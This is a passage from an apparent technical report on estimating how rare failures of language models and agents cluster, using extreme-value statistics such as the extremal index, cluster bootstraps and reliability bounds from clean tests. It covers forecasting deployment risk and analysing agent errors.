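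Ferro and Segers estimate the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which creates many artificial logs from the real one and recalculates θ̂ for each. The procedure resamples whole clusters and the long gaps between them, then alternates the two, because drawing single failures at random would destroy the clustering. In the example, it would have only five clusters and four long gaps to draw from. None of the artificial logs could contain a cluster of four or more failures, although the real process may well produce such clusters.

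*Estimating the Extremal Index and Its Uncertainty* (Bonny, 2025), a student research report from EPFL, replaces the bootstrap with a formula. For each cluster and each long gap, the formula calculates how much the estimate would change if that item had slightly more weight, then adds up the squares of these changes. In tests on simulated series of 1,000 observations, with thresholds between the 60th and 95th percentiles, the formula gave nearly the same standard deviations as 300 bootstrap resamples and took much less time to compute.

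Bonny also reports that the 90% confidence intervals contain the true θ for most thresholds, but the stated true value, 0.476, doesn't match the simulation as described. Each simulated value is the largest of three neighboring draws after weighting them by 1, 0.7 and 0.5. The limiting index is 1 for the exponential draws that Bonny specifies, and would be 1/2.2, or about 0.455, for the heavy-tailed draws more common in such tests. The comparison between the two standard deviations doesn't depend on the true value, but it uses at least 50 exceedances at every threshold, so it is weak evidence about a log with only twelve.

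### Logs that mix many users

All the estimators so far measure distance by position in the log. In a provider's log, many other users' queries lie between one user's attempts. The platform that Nixon and colleagues studied received about 190 requests per second on average. If a user there retries after a minute, the two attempts are more than 11,000 positions apart. The runs estimator with a run length of 10 or 50 would put them in separate clusters.

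A run length of 12,000 would join them, but it might also join unrelated failures. How often this happens depends on the failure rate. At one failure in 10,000 queries, a stretch of 12,000 positions contains 1.2 unrelated failures on average, so the clusters would be meaningless. At one in a million, the average is 0.012, so false matches would be rare. The intervals estimator also works better at the lower rate, because a gap of 12,000 is close to zero when the average gap is a million. Interleaving therefore does little harm when failures are very rare and people retry quickly. If a user returns the next day, the two attempts are about 17 million positions apart, and no run length can connect them without also joining many unrelated failures.

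Before looking for clusters, the analyst can sort the log by user, with the users in random order, and then by time within each user, so that each person's attempts are next to each other. Sorting does not change the chance of at least one failure, because the largest of n scores is the same in any order, but it discards information about timing, such as how many failures different users might cause in the same afternoon.

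Failures can also be grouped by something other than user. If the twelve failures in the example came from several people, some of whom used the same wording, they could be grouped by wording. The table treats all failures in a group as one cluster, which amounts to using the blocks estimator with natural boundaries instead of fixed ones.

| Grouping | Positions of the failures in each group | Groups | θ̂ |
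|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the log (run length 10) | 120, 121, 122; 362, 363; 393, 395, 396; 1006, 1007, 1008; 1103 | 5 | 0.42 |
| Conversation | 120, 122; 121; 362, 393, 396; 363; 395; 1006, 1008; 1007; 1103 | 8 | 0.67 |
| User | 120, 122, 1007; 121, 1006, 1008; 362, 393, 396; 363; 395; 1103 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Similar text | 120, 122, 362, 363, 393, 396, 1007, 1103; 121, 1006, 1008; 395 | 3 | 0.25 |

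The same twelve failures give estimates from 0.25 to 0.67, depending on how they are grouped. The right grouping leaves the clusters approximately independent of each other, as the compound Poisson model assumes. Grouping by conversation is probably too narrow for chatbots, since people often retry in a new chat. Grouping by user catches these retries, but misses repeated failures from a prompt that circulates on a forum or from a customer who uses several accounts. Grouping by task would come closest to making the clusters independent, but the analyst has to infer the task from the text and the timing.

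Grouping by text can connect prompts from different accounts, but the result depends on the rule for how similar two prompts must be. Chains of similar prompts are a particular problem. If A resembles B and B resembles C, a rule that links every similar pair groups A with C even if they have little in common. Similar text also doesn't guarantee a similar risk, as the paraphrases in the study by Angell and colleagues showed.

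An analyst can check for remaining dependence between groups by keeping only the first failure of each group and applying the intervals estimator to those positions in the original log. If the groups are independent, the result should be close to 1. For the eight conversations in the example, it is 0.62, which suggests that failures in different conversations still cluster, though seven gaps are far too few to be sure.

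Groups that are too broad make the estimate depend on the length of the log, which an extremal index shouldn't do. Suppose a program sends 10,000 queries a day from one template, and one in a thousand fails. The template produces about 10 failures on the first day and 300 within a month. If they all count as one cluster, θ̂ for this traffic falls from 0.1 after the first day to 0.003 after a month. Comparing the estimates from half of the log and all of it would reveal the problem.

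To avoid it, the analyst can split each group wherever it has a long pause, measured in minutes or in the group's own queries rather than in positions in the full log. People may take minutes or hours to retry, while programs often need only seconds, so one pause length won't suit both. The analyst should report how much θ̂ changes when the chosen pause length is shorter or longer.

### When no failure has occurred

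A log without failures contains no direct information about how failures cluster, but software may still return a number. Ferro and Coelho's code returns 1 if there are no exceedances or exactly one. The function described in R Documentation's *exi {evd}* also returns 1 for exactly one exceedance, but it returns "not a number" for none. The 1 is a default value and not evidence that the queries are independent.

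The alternative is to estimate θ from near misses. The analyst gives every query a continuous score, sets a threshold low enough to produce plenty of exceedances, and assumes that actual failures would cluster in the same way. If 80 of a million scored queries exceed the threshold, the exceedance rate is one in 12,500, so a failure that affects one query in a million is 80 times rarer than the exceedances used to estimate θ.

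The main assumption is that clustering stays the same over that distance. Estimating θ at several thresholds partly tests this. If the estimates are 0.3 at the one-in-a-hundred, one-in-a-thousand and one-in-12,500 levels, assuming 0.3 at the one-in-a-million level is reasonable, though it remains an extrapolation. If they rise from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5, as they would for Gaussian scores, even 0.5 is probably too low for the one-in-a-million level.

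The score must also rank the highest-scoring queries roughly by how close they came to causing a failure. A classifier that reacts to alarming words might give its highest scores to requests for crime fiction, and θ̂ would then measure how those requests cluster instead of how failures do. Even with a good score, near misses and failures may cluster for different reasons. If users ask for variations mainly after they get a forbidden answer, an estimate of cluster size based on near misses will be too low.

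Finally, the score has to match the forecast, so a forecast of the worst-query risk uses elicitation probabilities and a forecast of actual failures uses scores of the sampled outputs.

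## How does clustering change the forecast?

An analyst can use an estimate of θ to correct a forecast of rare failures. If the marginal failure rate p stays fixed, clustering makes a deployment less likely to have any failures and lowers the worst-query risk. It also makes large numbers of failures more likely and weakens the evidence from a clean test. The expected number of failures, np, stays the same.

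For the worst-query risk, θ is the index of the elicitation probabilities. For the other forecasts, it is the index of the actual failures.

### The chance of any failure

Clusters of failures occur like unrelated events, and a deployment of n queries has θnp of them on average. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − e^(−θnp)

| Expected failures, np | Chance of any failure, θ = 1 | Chance of any failure, θ = 0.2 | Limit under any dependence |
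|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 63% | 18% | 100% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 86% | 100% |

When np, the expected number of failures, is small, clustering divides the chance of at least one failure by the mean cluster size, which is five here. Clustering hardly matters when np is large, so a developer who expects 30 failures can be more than 99% sure of seeing at least one with either value of θ.

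The last column shows the *union bound*, np. The chance of any failure can't exceed np, however the queries are related. To see why, let N be the number of failures, and let I be 1 if there is any failure and 0 otherwise. I is never larger than N, so the average of I, which is the chance of any failure, is never larger than the average of N, which is np.

Dependent queries can reach the bound if their failures are more evenly spaced than those of independent queries. Suppose a bug makes a service fail on exactly every millionth query, and nobody knows where the count started. A given query then fails with probability one in a million, and a deployment of a million queries always has exactly one failure. Independent queries with the same failure probability would have a 63% chance of at least one failure. Leadbetter's condition D(uₙ) excludes such regular patterns, which is why θ can't be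 above 1 under that condition.

For small np, the union bound and the independence formula give almost the same answer. A developer who knows p but not θ can therefore get a cautious forecast of the chance of at least one failure by assuming independence.

Clustering also delays the first failure. If p is one in a million, the first failure comes after about a million queries on average when the queries are independent, and after about five million when θ is 0.2. But in the clustered case, an average of four more failures come with it.

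### The number of failures

If a deployment has two expected failures and θ = 0.2, the number of clusters has a Poisson distribution with mean 0.4. This example assumes that cluster sizes follow a geometric distribution with mean five, as in the max-autoregressive process.

| | Independent | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 2 | 18 |
| No failure | 13.5% | 67.0% |
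| 1 to 4 failures | 81.2% | 16.8% |
| 5 to 9 failures | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| 10 or more failures | 0.005% | 6.5% |

The variance is the expected number of clusters times the mean squared cluster size, 0.4 × 45. The chance of ten or more failures takes more work, because ten failures can come from one large cluster or from several smaller ones. Robert uses a method that insurers developed to add up claims, Panjer's recursion. If π(j) is the share of clusters with j failures and P(m) is the chance of exactly m failures in total, then

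P(0) = e^(−θnp)

P(m) = (θnp/m) × [1 × π(1) × P(m−1) + 2 × π(2) × P(m−2) + … + m × π(m) × P(0)]

In the example, P(0) is 0.670, P(1) is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.670 = 0.054, and P(2) is 0.2 × (0.2 × 0.054 + 2 × 0.16 × 0.670) = 0.045. The chances of zero to nine failures add up to 93.5%, so the chance of ten or more is 6.5%. Robert also runs the recursion backwards to estimate the cluster sizes from the shares of blocks in a log that contain zero, one, two or more exceedances. He doesn't need to decide which exceedances belong to the same cluster.

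If every cluster had exactly five failures, the chance of ten or more would be 6.2%, hardly different from the geometric case. But the chance of twenty or more would be 0.08% instead of 1.0%.

An analyst who knows nothing about the clusters can extend the union bound. Deployments average np failures, and each deployment with k or more adds at least k to the total, so the chance of k or more can't exceed np/k. In the example, the chance of ten or more failures is at most 20%. Assuming independence gives 0.005%, which could be a large underestimate.

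The number a developer should care about depends on the harm. Jones and colleagues stress high-stakes risks, for which a single failure can be catastrophic. If a model reveals a working method for making a nerve agent, people can copy the answer, so a second leak adds little harm. Clustering reduces this kind of risk. In the example, it lowers the chance of at least one failure from 86.5% to 33%.

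If a model gives wrong drug doses, each failure may hurt a different patient, so the expected harm is the same with or without clusters. But clustering makes the number of failures vary more between deployments. An incident team that can handle nine cases would be overwhelmed in about one deployment in fifteen if failures cluster, but almost never if they are independent.

The best measure of harm depends on the source of the clusters. If one user gets the same forbidden answer five times, the last four probably do little extra damage, so the expected number of clusters, 0.4, measures the harm better than the expected number of failures. If a company's template fails for five different customers, the expected number of failures is the better measure.

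### The worst query

The worst of n related queries is about as bad as the worst of θn independent ones. The correction to the Gumbel-tail method is therefore to replace n with θn.

1. The forecast score for n independent queries is Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. Replacing n with θn adds −(log θ)/a.
2. The slope a is negative, so this term equals (log θ)/|a|, which is zero or negative. The score goes down unless θ = 1.
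3. The score and the probability are related by −log Q_p = e^(−Q_ψ). Lowering the score by (log 1/θ)/|a| multiplies −log Q_p by θ^(−1/|a|).

With |a| = 4 and θ = 0.1, the factor is 10^(1/4), or about 1.78. For a forecast of 0.01, multiplying −log Q_p by this factor raises it from 4.61 to 8.19, so the corrected forecast is about 0.00028.

The same factor has a much smaller effect on high probabilities. It lowers a forecast of 0.5 to 0.29, but a forecast of 0.0001 to less than one in ten million. A steeper line also reduces the effect. With |a| = 10, the forecast of 0.01 falls only to 0.003.

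The drop from 0.01 to 0.00028 is about 1.6 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst query for specific harmful outputs were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average. Even for an index as low as 0.1, the correction can therefore be about as large as the method's ordinary error. A developer with only a rough estimate of θ might reasonably leave the forecast uncorrected, since it would err on the side of caution.

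Another option is to keep the original level and correct the chance that the worst query exceeds it. For independent queries and a perfectly fitted line, that chance is 63%. With θ = 0.1, the chance falls to 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%.

To estimate the aggregate risk, the analyst can simulate a deployment by drawing whole groups of related queries instead of drawing each elicitation probability separately. In the earlier example, where each prompt is sent ten times and one prompt in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1, this gives the correct 48% instead of 63%.

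### What a clean test proves

Let θ_eval be the index of the failures in a test of m queries. A model with failure rate p passes the test without a failure with probability of about e^(−θ_eval × mp). The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Since −log 0.05 is about 3, the bound is

p ≤ 3/(θ_eval × m)

For 1,000 independent queries, this gives the 0.3% mentioned at the start. With θ_eval = 0.2, it gives 1.5%.

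Engineers who test safety-critical software have the same problem. A protection system for a nuclear power plant typically has to get through a long series of tests without any failure before it goes into service. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model by Klotz in which one failure is followed by another with probability λ. In this model, m tests in a row all succeed with probability

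(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(m−1)

The fraction (1 − λ)p/(1 − p) is the chance of a failure right after a success. It must have this value to keep the overall failure rate at p. For small p, the whole expression is close to e^(−(1−λ)mp), so 1 − λ takes the place of θ_eval. This makes sense, because each failure ends its cluster with probability 1 − λ.

With λ = 0.8, software with a failure rate of 0.3% passes all 1,000 tests about 55% of the time. If the tests were independent, it would pass them all only 5% of the time.

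*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a companion paper by the same researchers, gives several reasons why software failures cluster. One is that successive inputs can enter the set on which the software fails and stay there for a while. Another is that a failure can corrupt the program's internal state, which makes the next failure more likely. A chatbot user who keeps rewording a dangerous request would produce the first pattern.

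The analyst cannot estimate θ_eval from a test with no failures. But if the test consists of independent groups of equal size, the analyst can still calculate a conservative upper bound on p without knowing θ_eval. A single query fails with probability p on average, so a group has at least one failure with probability p or more, however its queries depend on each other. The probability that all G groups pass is therefore at most (1 − p)^G, which gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/G.

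For fifty questions with twenty rewordings each, this bound is 6%. It would be 0.3% if all the rewordings were independent, and the right value lies between the two. In the check by Angell and colleagues, 25 paraphrases counted for about as much as five to eight unrelated requests. If the same ratio applied here, θ_eval would be between 0.2 and 0.32, and the bound would be between 0.9% and 1.5%.

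If the test produces failures, the analyst should count clusters rather than individual failures. For independent events, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is 3.0 after none, 4.7 after one and 10.5 after five. Suppose a test of 10,000 queries has five failures in a single cluster and θ_eval is known to be 0.2. The bound on p is 4.7/(0.2 × 10,000), or about 0.24%. Treating the five failures as independent would give 10.5/10,000, or about 0.11%.

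### When more clean tests lower confidence

Salako and Zhao account for doubts about independence in a Bayesian assessment. The assessor states how likely different failure rates are and how likely it is that the outcomes are correlated. The method then finds which of all the prior distributions consistent with these statements gives the least confidence in the required bound on p.

In the worst case, the prior places its probability of positive correlation at λ = 1. The software then either fails every test or passes every test, so the chance that it passes them all is 1 − p, regardless of the number of tests. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

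An invented example with three hypotheses shows how. An assessor's initial beliefs are

- 90% that p is 0.0001 and failures are independent
- 9% that p is 0.01 and failures are independent
- 1% that p is 0.01 and λ is 1

The assessor's confidence in the low failure rate rises from 90% to 98.8% after 1,000 clean queries, then falls to 97.1% after 10,000 and 0.4% after 100,000. A model that fails once in 10,000 independent queries would get through 100,000 without a failure only 0.005% of the time, compared with 99% for the all-or-nothing model. A longer clean record therefore gives more support to the hypothesis that failures come all at once.

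If one of the 100,000 queries had failed by itself, λ = 1 would be impossible, and confidence in the low failure rate would be close to 100%. In their more general analysis, Salako and Zhao also report that tests without failures eventually lower confidence unless the assessor was confident enough beforehand, and that a record with no failures can support less confidence than a record with some.

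The example is extreme, because few real tests have queries that must all pass or all fail together. The collapse also disappears if the assessor thinks the software may have no faults. If the 90% applied to p = 0, confidence after 100,000 clean queries would be 98.9%. But a failure rate of exactly zero is hard to believe for a language model that samples its answers at random.

### From the test to the deployment

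The bound from a clean test and the formula for the chance of any failure are easy to combine. Let θ_deploy be the index of the failures in a deployment of n queries. The expected number of clusters is θ_deploy × np, and p is at most 3/(θ_eval × m), so

expected clusters ≤ 3 × (θ_deploy/θ_eval) × (n/m)

If failures cluster equally in testing and deployment, the two extremal indexes cancel in the bound on the chance of at least one failure, so a developer can calculate that bound without knowing θ. The expected number of failures is at most 3n/(θ_eval × m), which still depends on θ_eval.

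Suppose a beta test of a million queries has produced no failure, and the developer wants a forecast for the next 100,000 queries.

| θ_eval | θ_deploy | Bound on p | Bound on the chance of any failure | Bound on expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000003 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.000015 | 26% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.000003 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.000015 | 78% | 1.5 |

The first two rows show the cancellation. Equal clustering gives both the test and the deployment fewer separate chances to produce a failure. However, the bound on the expected number of failures is five times as high in the second row as in the first.

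In the third row, the developer has removed near-duplicates from the test, but the deployment contains them. A forecast that assumes independence gives 26%, which is too high. In the fourth row, the test consists of clusters, for example because a few beta testers each sent many similar prompts, while the deployment consists of unrelated queries. The same 26% is then far too low. The bounds are useful only for short forecasts, because for a deployment as long as the test, the bound in the first two rows would be 95%.

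Removing duplicates can also change p, and the third row is correct only if it doesn't. If users send rare risky prompts five times and all others once, the failure rate in the deployment is about five times the rate in the deduplicated test. The expected number of failures can be as high as 1.5, and the chance of any failure depends on how the copies fail:

- If a risky prompt always fails, its five copies fail together and θ_deploy is 0.2. The bound on the chance of any failure is 26%.
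- If a risky prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.01, its copies fail almost independently and θ_deploy is about 0.98. The bound is 77%.

The second case seems more realistic, judging by logs of real use, since most people who resend a prompt do so because the first attempt didn't work. A deduplicated test can therefore make a deployment look much safer than it is. To avoid this, the developer can weight each distinct prompt by how often users send it.

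### Cluster peaks or all exceedances

Clustering also affects the fit of the tail itself. Hydrologists and engineers often handle it with *peaks over threshold*. They group the exceedances into clusters, keep only the highest value in each, and fit a curve to these peaks as if they were independent. The usual curve is the generalized Pareto distribution, in which an exceedance is more than y above the threshold with probability

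(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ and the shape ξ come from the data. The alternative is to fit the curve to all exceedances, then correct for clustering by finding the level that one observation in θn exceeds instead of one in n.

*Improved estimation for temporally clustered extremes* (Fawcett and Walshaw, 2007) used simulations to compare fitting only the cluster peaks with fitting all exceedances. Fitting only the peaks could seriously bias the estimates under every declustering rule tested, while fitting all exceedances made the bias negligible. The usual standard errors were then too small, because the fit treated dependent observations as independent, but the researchers could inflate them to match the true uncertainty.

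*Estimating return levels from serially dependent extremes* (2012) adds that declustering wastes data, and that using all exceedances can be more accurate and more precise if the analyst estimates θ well. *Sea-surge and wind speed extremes* (2015) extends the simulations, with 1,000 series of 10,000 observations each. A *return level* is the level that the process exceeds on average once in a given number of years. The next table shows the average error for a process with θ = 0.328, with the root mean squared error in brackets.

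| Return period | Cluster peaks | All exceedances, intervals estimator | All exceedances, K-gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | −0.040 (0.060) | −0.032 (0.049) | −0.020 (0.041) |
| 50 years | −0.054 (0.072) | −0.031 (0.061) | −0.031 (0.052) |
| 1,000 years | −0.078 (0.079) | −0.041 (0.070) | −0.032 (0.059) |

On average, every method puts the levels too low, but using the peaks gives the largest bias, which also grows fastest with the return period. This may be partly because the run length joins unrelated clusters, and each wrongly joined pair loses one of its peaks. Fawcett and Walshaw's estimates of θ averaged 0.280 with a run length of 10, but only 0.197 with a run length of 30.

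The K-gaps estimator performed best here, but that result used the ideal value of K, which an analyst wouldn't know. Fawcett and Walshaw therefore recommend the intervals estimator, which has no parameter to tune.

In three years of sea-surge data from Newlyn, the 95% interval for the 50-year level was 0.80 to 2.09 meters using cluster peaks and 0.71 to 1.02 meters using all exceedances. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of using all exceedances, because the two intervals come from different methods. The standard errors, 0.14 and 0.09 meters, differ less. For an engineer who needs one number to build to, *Sea-surge and wind speed extremes* recommends a Bayesian prediction that allows for both uncertain parameters and the randomness of future observations.

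### Peaks and the Gumbel-tail line

The worst problem with using peaks is finding the clusters, but this may not arise in a language model evaluation, because the developer usually knows which queries belong together. Keeping only the peak of each cluster still discards most of the data. If 1,000 test queries form 40 families of 25 paraphrases, there are only 40 peaks. The Gumbel-tail method would fit its line to the ten highest, which are a quarter of all the peaks and hardly count as a tail.

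The forecast must also measure the deployment's size in the same units as the fit. Suppose the deployment has a million queries, in families of the same size, and the scores have an extremal index of θ = 0.2.

- A line fitted to all queries describes single queries, so the analyst reads it at θn = 200,000.
- A line fitted to the peaks describes families, so the analyst reads it at 1,000,000/25 = 40,000.

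Both lines give the same level if they fit the data. A family of 25 queries has five exceedances on average if it has any, so it is five times as likely as a single query to exceed a high level. Reading the line for the peaks at a million instead of 40,000 would give the forecast for a deployment 25 times as large. Multiplying 40,000 by θ would correct for clustering twice and give the forecast for a deployment one-fifth the size.

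Fitting all queries therefore seems better in most cases. As long as the families in the test represent those in the deployment, the share of queries above a given score is a reasonable estimate even when the queries are related, and only the uncertainty needs correcting. Smith (1990), in *Regional Estimation from Spatially Dependent Data*, describes the same situation for measurements from many sites in one region, where conventional estimation methods ignore the dependence between sites even if the model for each site is correct.

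### Resampling whole groups

Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the things their forecasts still lack. The *cluster bootstrap* can supply them. For a test with G groups of related queries, it works as follows.

1. Draw G groups at random from the test, with replacement. Keep every query in each group, so that a group drawn twice contributes all its scores twice.
2. Refit the line to the ten highest scores of this artificial test and calculate the forecast.
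3. Repeat both steps, say, 1,000 times.
4. Use the range that contains the middle 95% of the forecasts as the interval.

The library by Chandrahas does this for average scores, but it matters more for a tail fit. Suppose 1,000 queries form 40 families, and one family supplies all ten of the highest scores. A bootstrap that draws single queries will include at least one of those ten in almost every artificial test, so the forecasts will agree closely and the interval will be narrow. A bootstrap that draws whole families will leave that family out about 36% of the time. The forecast then rests on the other 39 families, so the interval reflects how much the forecast depends on that one family.

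For a time series without natural groups, Fawcett and Walshaw resample blocks of neighboring observations instead. They also adjust the interval for bias and skewness, because they had found earlier that adjusted intervals contain the true value at a rate closer to the intended one than simple percentile intervals do.

Clustered standard errors are a faster alternative. *LUCID* (2026), a paper on evaluating the reasoning of language models, gives a general formula for fitted parameters. The formula requires independent groups, and enough of them that no single group dominates.

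Rare failures often violate the last condition. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 groups, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. With 11 to 20 groups, significance tests designed to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. In a tail fit, only the groups with the highest scores count toward this minimum. A test with 400 families exceeds 50, but its ten highest scores may come from only three families.

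For small clustered tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favors a Bayesian interval over clustered standard errors. The interval comes from a model in which each group of questions has its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate. The paper compared the two methods on average scores, and forecasting rare failures would need a similar model for the elicitation probabilities.

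The cluster bootstrap can't draw a family that the test didn't contain, so it doesn't cover the risk that the deployment includes a more dangerous kind of query. It also can't show whether the tail stays straight beyond the data. If the test has only yes-or-no outcomes and no failures, every artificial test has none either, and the bootstrap gives an interval from zero to zero. The analyst then has to use 3/(θ_eval × m), or 3/G if θ_eval is unknown.

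## How do failures cluster inside and between agent trajectories?

An agent sends the model a new query at every step, usually with a record of the earlier steps. If the agent misreads a file at step 3, the misreading may still be in the record at step 30. Agent trajectories are therefore a likely source of clustered failures. Catastrophic failures are too rare to count, so most studies of agents count ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong command, which may cluster differently from rare dangerous actions.

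### The hazard at each step

Suppose a single failure ruins a task, as when an agent deletes a database that has no backup. The *hazard* at step t, written hₜ, is the chance of this failure at step t, given that it hasn't happened earlier. The chance of surviving N steps is

S(N) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_N)

This formula holds however the steps depend on one another, because each hazard is conditional on the earlier steps. If the steps are independent and equally risky, every hazard equals the marginal failure rate p, and S(N) is (1 − p)^N. With p = 1%, fewer than half of trajectories survive 69 steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use this calculation as a baseline in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and warn that dependence can make the true survival rate much higher or lower.

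The hazard is an average over all trajectories that have survived so far, so it can fall even if no trajectory gets safer. Suppose half of all tasks have a 2% chance of failure at each step and the other half have none. The hazard starts at 1%. After 100 steps, 12% of the surviving trajectories have a risky task, so the hazard is about 0.2%. Overall, 57% of trajectories survive 100 steps, compared with 37% if every step had an independent 1% risk.

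The hazard can also rise. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a trajectory is clean, contaminated or failed. A contaminated trajectory contains an error, such as a false belief about a file, that hasn't yet caused lasting damage. At each step, a clean trajectory has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, while a contaminated one has a 5% chance of failing permanently and may also become clean again.

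Every trajectory starts clean, so the hazard is zero at the first step and rises as contamination builds up. The next table shows what happens if a developer tests the agent on 10-step tasks and assumes the hazard stays the same on 100-step tasks.

| Chance of recovery per step | Survive 10 steps | Forecast for 100 steps | True survival over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 57% | 11% |
| 25% | 97% | 72% | 64% |

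Without recovery, the short test gives a survival rate about five times too high. The extremal index can't correct this error, because it assumes a stationary sequence, and a trajectory that always starts clean isn't stationary. A developer should therefore test tasks about as long as those in deployment.

### Do errors cause more errors?

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent trajectories from tests in software engineering, computer use and science. They had labels marking every step as correct or wrong for the first two areas. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

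If each step depended only on the one before, a run of wrong steps would end after each step with probability 59.6% in software engineering and 41.9% in computer use. Using these probabilities as the extremal indexes gives mean cluster sizes of 1.7 and 2.4 steps. The real clusters are probably larger, because an agent can take a correct step and still hold the false belief that led to its earlier mistakes.

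But these figures could arise even if no error caused another. Suppose agents make mistakes on 44% of steps in one task out of ten and on 0.4% of steps in the others, and no mistake affects any other. A wrong step is then more likely to come from one of the hard tasks, so the next step is wrong 41% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. These rates are almost the same as those in the software engineering data.

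The table compares this explanation with one in which errors persist from step to step. Each trajectory has 28 steps, the average length in the software engineering data, and the overall error rate is about 4.8% in every column.

| | Independent errors | Errors persist | Some tasks are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 4.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 4.8% | 40% | 41% |
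| Trajectories without an error | 25% | 42% | 80% |
| Average errors in the other trajectories | 1.8 | 2.3 | 6.8 |

The last two columns have nearly the same dependence between neighboring steps but very different shares of clean trajectories. To choose between them, an analyst needs to compare several trajectories of the same task.

Wang, Wen and colleagues accept two results as evidence that a model's earlier steps have a causal effect on its later ones. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into a model's record of earlier steps and found that its later answers became less accurate. Another study compared repeated attempts at the same tasks by the same models. When an agent's tool call departed from the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too.

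They are more cautious about the rest. For example, GPT-4's file edits in one coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult files would also produce this pattern. They also cite a study of methods for predicting whether a trajectory will fail. Nearly all the comparisons behind the reported accuracy were between trajectories from different tasks, and early predictions within a single task were hardly better than chance.

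Task difficulty and persistent errors both produce clusters of failures. On a hard task, errors continue until the task ends, so a trajectory twice as long contains about twice as many, whereas a cluster caused by a false belief ends when the agent corrects the belief. An extremal index that describes trajectories of one length may therefore not apply to those of another.

### A hidden bad state

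A simple model shows how the extremal index depends on recovery. Suppose an agent occasionally enters a bad state that the log doesn't record, such as working in the wrong folder. In this state, each step fails with probability q, and after each step the agent leaves it with probability e. The agent never fails outside this state, and visits are rare enough that each ends long before the next begins.

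By O'Brien's result, the extremal index θ is the probability that a failure is the last in its cluster, so θ depends on what can happen after a failure.

1. The agent leaves the bad state with probability e. In that case, the failure was the last.
2. The agent stays and fails at the next step with probability (1 − e)q. In that case, the failure was not the last.
3. The agent stays but doesn't fail at the next step with probability (1 − e)(1 − q). It is then in the same position as before, so the probability that no further failure follows is again θ.

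Adding these up gives θ = e + (1 − e)(1 − q)θ, and therefore

θ = e/(q + e − qe)

With q = 0.5 and e = 0.1, θ is 0.1/0.55, or 0.18, and the mean cluster size is 5.5 failures. Visits last ten steps and produce five failures on average, but 9% of visits produce none, so the average over visits with at least one failure is 5.5.

A long visit to the bad state doesn't produce clusters if failures are rare during it. With q = 0.01 and e = 0.1, θ is 0.92. If every step in the bad state fails (q = 1), θ equals e, and the model becomes the Klotz model that Salako and Zhao use for software tests.

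Better recovery reduces the number of failures per visit more than the chance of at least one. If e rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while q stays at 0.5, the average number of failures per visit falls from 5 to 1. The share of visits with at least one failure falls only from 91% to 67%, because many agents fail before they recover. θ rises to 0.67. A developer who improves recovery therefore has to estimate both p and θ again.

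The end of a task can also end a cluster. With q = 0.5 and e = 0.01, the mean cluster size would be about 50 if the trajectory never ended. If each step also has a one-in-thirty chance of ending the task, and the next task starts in the good state, the mean falls to about 12. Clusters would be larger if the agent stored a false belief in memory and carried it into the next task.

The probability e is hard to measure. Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task in 30.5% of trajectories with at least one mistake. In software engineering, agents solved 72% of tasks even though they overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time. Failing tests and error messages forced them to correct it. In computer use, agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of tasks. These rates cover whole trajectories, so they don't give e directly, but they suggest that e depends strongly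 on the feedback the agent gets.

Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed trajectories in more detail. The error typically entered 18% of the way through. In 68 trajectories, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 60 of these no agent acted on it. In 34 trajectories, agents retried, changed the plan or responded in some other way, but they never fully removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it excludes trajectories in which agents recovered completely, which may explain why e appears very low. A language model annotated the trajectories, and the researchers had not yet checked its labels against human ones.

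### Precedents in software testing

Engineers studied clustered failures in conventional software long before language models. In 1988, Bishop and Pullen reported that failures occur under particular input conditions rather than evenly across all inputs. Failures can cluster when successive inputs stay in a region where the software fails, an explanation that Salako and Zhao trace to Ammann and Knight (1988) and Bishop (1993). Such a region acts as a hidden bad state.

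Clustering lengthens the wait for a first failure, which fits the subtitle of Bishop's paper, "why you can wait a long time for a big bug to fail". Strigini (1996) examined how correlation between successive failures affects reliability testing and added other causes, such as a growing probability that the inputs will enter a failure region. Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000) built a general model in which correlated executions produce clusters of failures.

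*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) applies this tradition to language models. It uses a *hidden Markov model*, in which an unobserved state changes from task to task and determines the chance of success. Unlike the simple model above, this one can have several states, and the language model can fail in any of them.

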